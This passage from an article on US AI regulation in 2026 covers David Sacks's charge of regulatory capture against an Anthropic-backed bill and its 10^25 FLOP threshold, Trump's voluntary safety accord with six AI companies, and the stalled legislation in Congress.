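David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping rules for its own benefit. In October, he had objected more specifically to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as a frontier model, and that Sacks expected this threshold to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

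Sacks is right that the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is low. GPT-4 passed it in 2023, and the largest runs now probably use about 700 times as much compute. But because methods have improved, 10²⁵ FLOP now produces a much more capable model than it did in 2023. The threshold should rise with the frontier if the law is meant to cover the few companies there, but it should arguably fall if the law is meant to cover every model that can do a certain amount of damage.

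The charge of self-interest is harder to settle. Large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones, so Anthropic might gain from strict rules, as DuPont hoped to. California's frontier AI law already addresses part of this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The proposed wait would also be an odd way to seek an advantage, since it would mainly hold back the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. DuPont's motives also had no bearing on whether the ozone hole was real.

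Others think the proposals are too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that federal law should set a minimum and let states go further, but doubts that good practice within companies can make the risks acceptable. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

### What the US government has done

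President Trump's statements on AI risk and regulation have been mixed. On 14 September 2026, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later, he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

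The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on scale. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) notes that the president backed more data centres at the same time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Even if binding, they would place conditions on AI development without limiting its scale.

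Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by early December 2026. Newsweek reports that AI bills were still in committee and that a new Congress would meet in January. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, which would limit scale more than anything Amodei has proposed.

The November elections made a federal AI law more likely, but not necessarily a strict one. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of both houses to override. A bill requiring audits and incident reports might get that much support, or Trump might sign it, since the companies have already promised something similar. A cap on computing power would have to overcome the president's support for more data centres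 and the fear of falling behind China.
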